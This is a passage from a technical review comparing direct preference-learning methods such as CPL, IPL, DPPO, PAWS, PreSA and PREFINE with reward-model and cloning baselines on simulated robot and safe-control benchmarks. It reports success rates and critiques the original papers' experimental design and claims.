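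PAWS has no reinforcement learning stage, but it does learn a score for each step, so it falls between the direct methods and those that use a reward model. Its weights are always positive, so it never lowers the probability of a rejected action. Lowering that probability is how CPL can end up favouring actions that appear nowhere in the data.

The developers tested their argument about credit on ten Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons. Weighting by segment gave an average success rate of 78 per cent, while weighting by single steps gave 67 per cent with a simple network and 63 with a transformer. In another test, they kept the trained transformer but added up its scores over 8 steps instead of 64, which lowered success from 78 to 64 per cent.

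The recordings suit this approach, however. They come in equal parts from four policies, ranging from poor to nearly expert, so most steps within a segment are of similar quality. The developers acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if quality varied from one action to the next, as it does when researchers add random noise to an expert's actions. The argument also barely applies to CPL, which already gives every action in a segment the same weight, apart from discounting.

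### CPL, IPL and DPPO with few comparisons

The main experiment in *PAWS* used 50 or 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, whereas CPL's original sparse datasets had 10,000. The design should have helped CPL, because the labels followed a rule close to CPL's own score and the methods had no recordings beyond the compared segments, so a reward model had no unlabelled behaviour to score. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the ten tasks and ten training runs per task.

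| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| CPL with a reference policy | 42.1 | 67.3 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| DPPO | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 500 comparisons, CPL beats cloning by 10 points but trails both reward-model methods. It trails P-IQL by about three standard errors. With 50 comparisons, CPL does worse than cloning, and the best method beats cloning by only about five points.

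CPL might have done better with more tuning. The researchers ran the baselines with the settings that Hejna and colleagues recommend, which were tuned on 10,000 comparisons. PAWS's 10 per cent target, by contrast, was the best value in a test on three of the same ten tasks. The researchers also evaluated PAWS every 250 training steps, but the baselines only every 5,000. All the scores are peaks of smoothed learning curves, so more frequent evaluation may help to catch a brief peak. These differences make PAWS's lead less certain, but they don't explain why CPL scored lower than P-IQL, which also ran on recommended settings.

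The cloning baseline copies every segment, good or bad. The best of the four recorded policies succeeded 95 per cent of the time on average and supplied a quarter of the data, so a method that identified that policy's segments and copied them could do very well. The study has no baseline that clones only the preferred segments, which would have tested this.

CPL with 500 comparisons scored below P-IQL on all four simulated walking and running robots. It clearly beat cloning only on the two-legged walker, where its return was 446, compared with 266 for cloning and 947 for P-IQL. The paper's claim that both versions of PAWS beat every baseline on all four robots is wrong. With 50 comparisons on HalfCheetah, for example, the simple-network version earned 810 and cloning earned 1,019.

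The researchers also trained CPL on answers they collected from people, without the predictor that Hejna and colleagues had used. Ten people each made 50 comparisons for two tasks, and each training run used one person's answers. On door opening, CPL succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 for P-IQL, 74 for cloning, 76 for IPL and 77 for Preference Transformer. On button pressing, CPL succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 45 for cloning and 53 for P-IQL.

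The choice of segments may have affected these results more than people's answers did. Cloning does not use the answers, yet it scored 26 points higher on the door task and 24 points lower on the button task than in the main experiment with 50 comparisons. All ten people probably judged the same 100 segments for each task. If so, the result depends on one small sample of behaviour per task.

### A second test of DPPO and IPL

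DPPO's very low scores in that experiment are partly unfair, because DPPO relies on unlabelled recordings and had none. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an earlier test that gave it more data. The test covered eight Meta-World tasks, with recordings saved while a policy was learning and 500 or 1,000 computed comparisons. The researchers averaged the scores of the last five policies from each of six runs instead of choosing the best scores.

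| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 40 | 44 |
| Preference Transformer | 41 | 39 |
| DPPO | 15 | 16 |
| IPL | 24 | 30 |
| Listwise reward model | 75 | 83 |

The figures are average success rates in per cent. Every method except DPPO trained its policy with implicit Q-learning, which reached 86 per cent with the true reward. On drawer opening with 500 comparisons, the plain reward model succeeded 98 per cent of the time, DPPO 36 per cent and IPL 19 per cent. IPL beat the plain reward model on three tasks, and the reward model succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time on each of them.

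Missing recordings therefore can't fully explain DPPO's poor results on Meta-World, and its settings may also have contributed. DPPO's smoothness term, which shifts segments by around 20 steps, was designed for 100-step segments. The segments here had 25 steps, so two segments 20 steps apart share only five. If the researchers kept the original setting, the term would have trained the predictor to ignore real differences between segments.

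They made new recordings because earlier studies had found that offline reinforcement learning can score well on D4RL, the benchmark used in the tests on human labels, even with the wrong reward. A good D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what people prefer, whether or not it uses a reward model.

The listwise method improves the reward model in two ways. First, it puts segments into ranked lists. To place a new segment, it collects a preference between that segment and the one in the middle of the list, then the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. In a list of 15, at most four preferences determine the new segment's position, which implies how it compares with all 15.

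Second, it replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with the total reward itself, kept positive:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1)+R(\sigma^2)}$$

Reward totals of 3 and 1 now imply a 75 per cent preference for the first segment, instead of 88 per cent. A prediction of 88 per cent requires the first total to be 7.4 times the second, so training spreads the high rewards further apart. On one button-pressing task, this change alone raised the plain reward model's success rate from 10 to 37 per cent, and the ranked lists raised it to 67.

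These gains are larger than most of the published gaps between direct and reward-model methods, so beating the plain reward model may be weak evidence that a direct method would beat the best reward model available. However, only the listwise method and one other reward-model baseline received more than independent pairs. Direct methods can also learn from rankings, and CPL has a loss for rankings, but the researchers did not try this. They also left out CPL and behaviour cloning.

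*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* presents a newer method that has features of both approaches. It first uses unlabelled recordings to learn a vector B(s,a) for every step, which helps to predict where the robot will go next. It then searches for a single vector z that explains the comparisons, and a policy trained to accept any such vector uses z to choose actions. The paper reports better results than existing offline methods. It describes the method as having no reward model, but its derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B(s,a), and under the paper's conditions z supplies the weights. The product of z and B(s,a) is then a score for each step, like the output of any reward model. The results are therefore better evidence for learning from unlabelled recordings first than for doing without a reward.

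### Adding safety labels to CPL

PreSA, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, extends CPL to tasks where the preferred behaviour may be dangerous. Besides the comparisons, each segment has a label that marks it as safe or unsafe. PreSA scores a segment by ψ(σ), its summed log-ratios to a cloned reference policy multiplied by a constant, and compares this with the average score z̄ over all segments:

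$$P[\sigma\text{ is safe}]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\psi(\sigma)-\bar z)\big)}$$

Training minimises the CPL loss while requiring the correct safety labels to have an average probability of at least 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the tasks. The weight on safety rises while the average is below this threshold.

The researchers used 38 simulated tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning whose robots and cars must avoid obstacles or obey speed limits. A script compared 10,000 pairs of segments by total reward and labelled the safety of each segment by its recorded cost. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The reward-model baseline, Safe-RLHF, learns a reward model and a cost model, then trains a transformer policy on their outputs. The table counts the tasks with a cost below 1 and gives the average normalised reward for each of DSRL's three task groups.

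| Method | Safe tasks, of 38 | Reward, SafetyGym | Reward, BulletGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 11 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Cloning safe segments | 21 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| PreSA | 31 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

PreSA was safe far more often than Safe-RLHF but earned less reward. Cloning whole safe trajectories was safe on as many tasks as PreSA and earned more reward on two of the three task groups. The researchers class this baseline among the methods that know the true rewards and costs, but it needs only a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory. It needs that label for the whole dataset, though, while PreSA used labels on 20,000 segments.

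The paper's main table covers 17 selected tasks and makes PreSA look safer than it was overall. PreSA's average cost is 0.78 on the selected SafetyGym tasks, but on all 21 SafetyGym tasks it is 1.23, which is over the limit.

A smaller experiment used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. The researchers trained ordinary CPL on people's overall preferences and Safe-RLHF on separate judgements of progress and safety. Human judges who did not know which method had produced a drive rated 77 per cent of CPL's drives as safe, against 63 per cent of Safe-RLHF's and 85 per cent of PreSA's. They also rated CPL slightly higher than Safe-RLHF for completing the task. Ordinary CPL therefore did better than a reward-model method with human labels, but with about 30 drives per method on each task, the difference between the two methods' safety ratings is less than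 twice its standard error. The experiment also had no cloning baseline.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains CPL on answers from a model that interprets images and text, because human labels are expensive.

### Making a trained controller safer with DPO

DPO's comparisons require shared states, which recorded robot trajectories rarely have. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) therefore generate one side of each comparison. At each state in a recording, they sample another action from the policy being trained. They treat the recorded action as the better of the two if the recording is safe and the worse if it is unsafe. The loss for safe recordings also includes a cloning term.

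These comparisons share a state, but nobody has judged them, and the policy's own action may be safe. By the researchers' count, the share of comparisons with contradictory safety labels fell from about 70 to 62 per cent during training on HalfCheetah, and from 54 to 38 per cent on a walking robot.

When β is small, the method seems close to simply cloning the safe actions and making the unsafe ones less likely. It also lowers the probability of actions drawn from the policy itself, but a small β gives these actions nearly equal weights. If the weights were exactly equal, lowering these probabilities would have no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

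For each of 12 DSRL tasks, the researchers used PREFINE to adjust a controller that earned high rewards at a high cost. They trained it on 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, sorted by logged cost without human judgement. PREFINE lowered the average cost from 5.7 to 0.4 and kept it under the limit on 11 tasks. The average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, so the claim that PREFINE retains expert-level performance is too strong. Cloning the safe trajectories gave an average reward of 0.57 and an average cost of 2.1, and was safe on six tasks.

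That cloning baseline looks weak compared with the one in the PreSA experiments. On the five tasks with a speed limit, its cost was between 3.2 and 5.2, although it copied only safe trajectories. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* reports lower costs, between 0.04 and 1.07, for cloning safe trajectories from the same benchmark, probably because it used every safe trajectory instead of 100. PREFINE still had a higher reward than this stronger baseline on the five tasks, 0.76 against 0.66, but the two were almost equally safe. The comparison is rough because the cost limits in the two studies were not identical.

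A more useful control would start from the same high-reward controller and clone the 100 safe trajectories without the DPO term, to show how much of PREFINE's success comes from cloning alone. Verma and colleagues instead tested DPO without the cloning term. Costs fell even further, but the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 steps. This fits the warning from research on language models that DPO can make good behaviour less likely along with bad, although the researchers did not measure the probabilities.

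### Wins, ties and losses

Only *PAWS* compares CPL, IPL and DPPO in their original form with both reward-model methods and cloning. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* has no cloning baseline, and PREFINE has no clear reward-model baseline. Verma and colleagues describe one of their baselines as direct preference learning in one place and as learning a reward model in another. All of these experiments were in simulation.

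The table counts tasks as wins, ties and losses for the direct method. Differences of up to 2 points in success rate, or 2 per cent in locomotion return, count as ties. On the safety tasks, a win means the direct method stayed under the cost limit and the baseline did not. The reward-model baseline is P-IQL in the PAWS experiments, the plain reward model in the listwise experiments and Safe-RLHF for PreSA. The cloning baseline copies all segments in the PAWS experiments and safe trajectories in the last two rows.

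| Direct method and test | Against a reward model | Against cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CPL, Meta-World, 50 comparisons | 0–3–7 | 0–5–5 |
| CPL, Meta-World, 500 comparisons | 3–2–5 | 7–2–1 |
| CPL, locomotion, 500 comparisons | 0–0–4 | 1–1–2 |
| CPL, Meta-World, 50 human comparisons | 0–0–2 | 1–0–1 |
| IPL, Meta-World, 500 comparisons | 1–0–9 | 4–5–1 |
| IPL, listwise recordings, 500 comparisons | 3–0–5 | Not tested |
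| DPPO without unlabelled data, 500 comparisons | 0–0–10 | 0–0–10 |
| DPPO, listwise recordings, 500 comparisons | 0–3–5 | Not tested |
| PreSA, 38 safety tasks | 21–16–1 | 5–28–5 |
| PREFINE, 12 safety tasks | Not tested | 5–7–0 |
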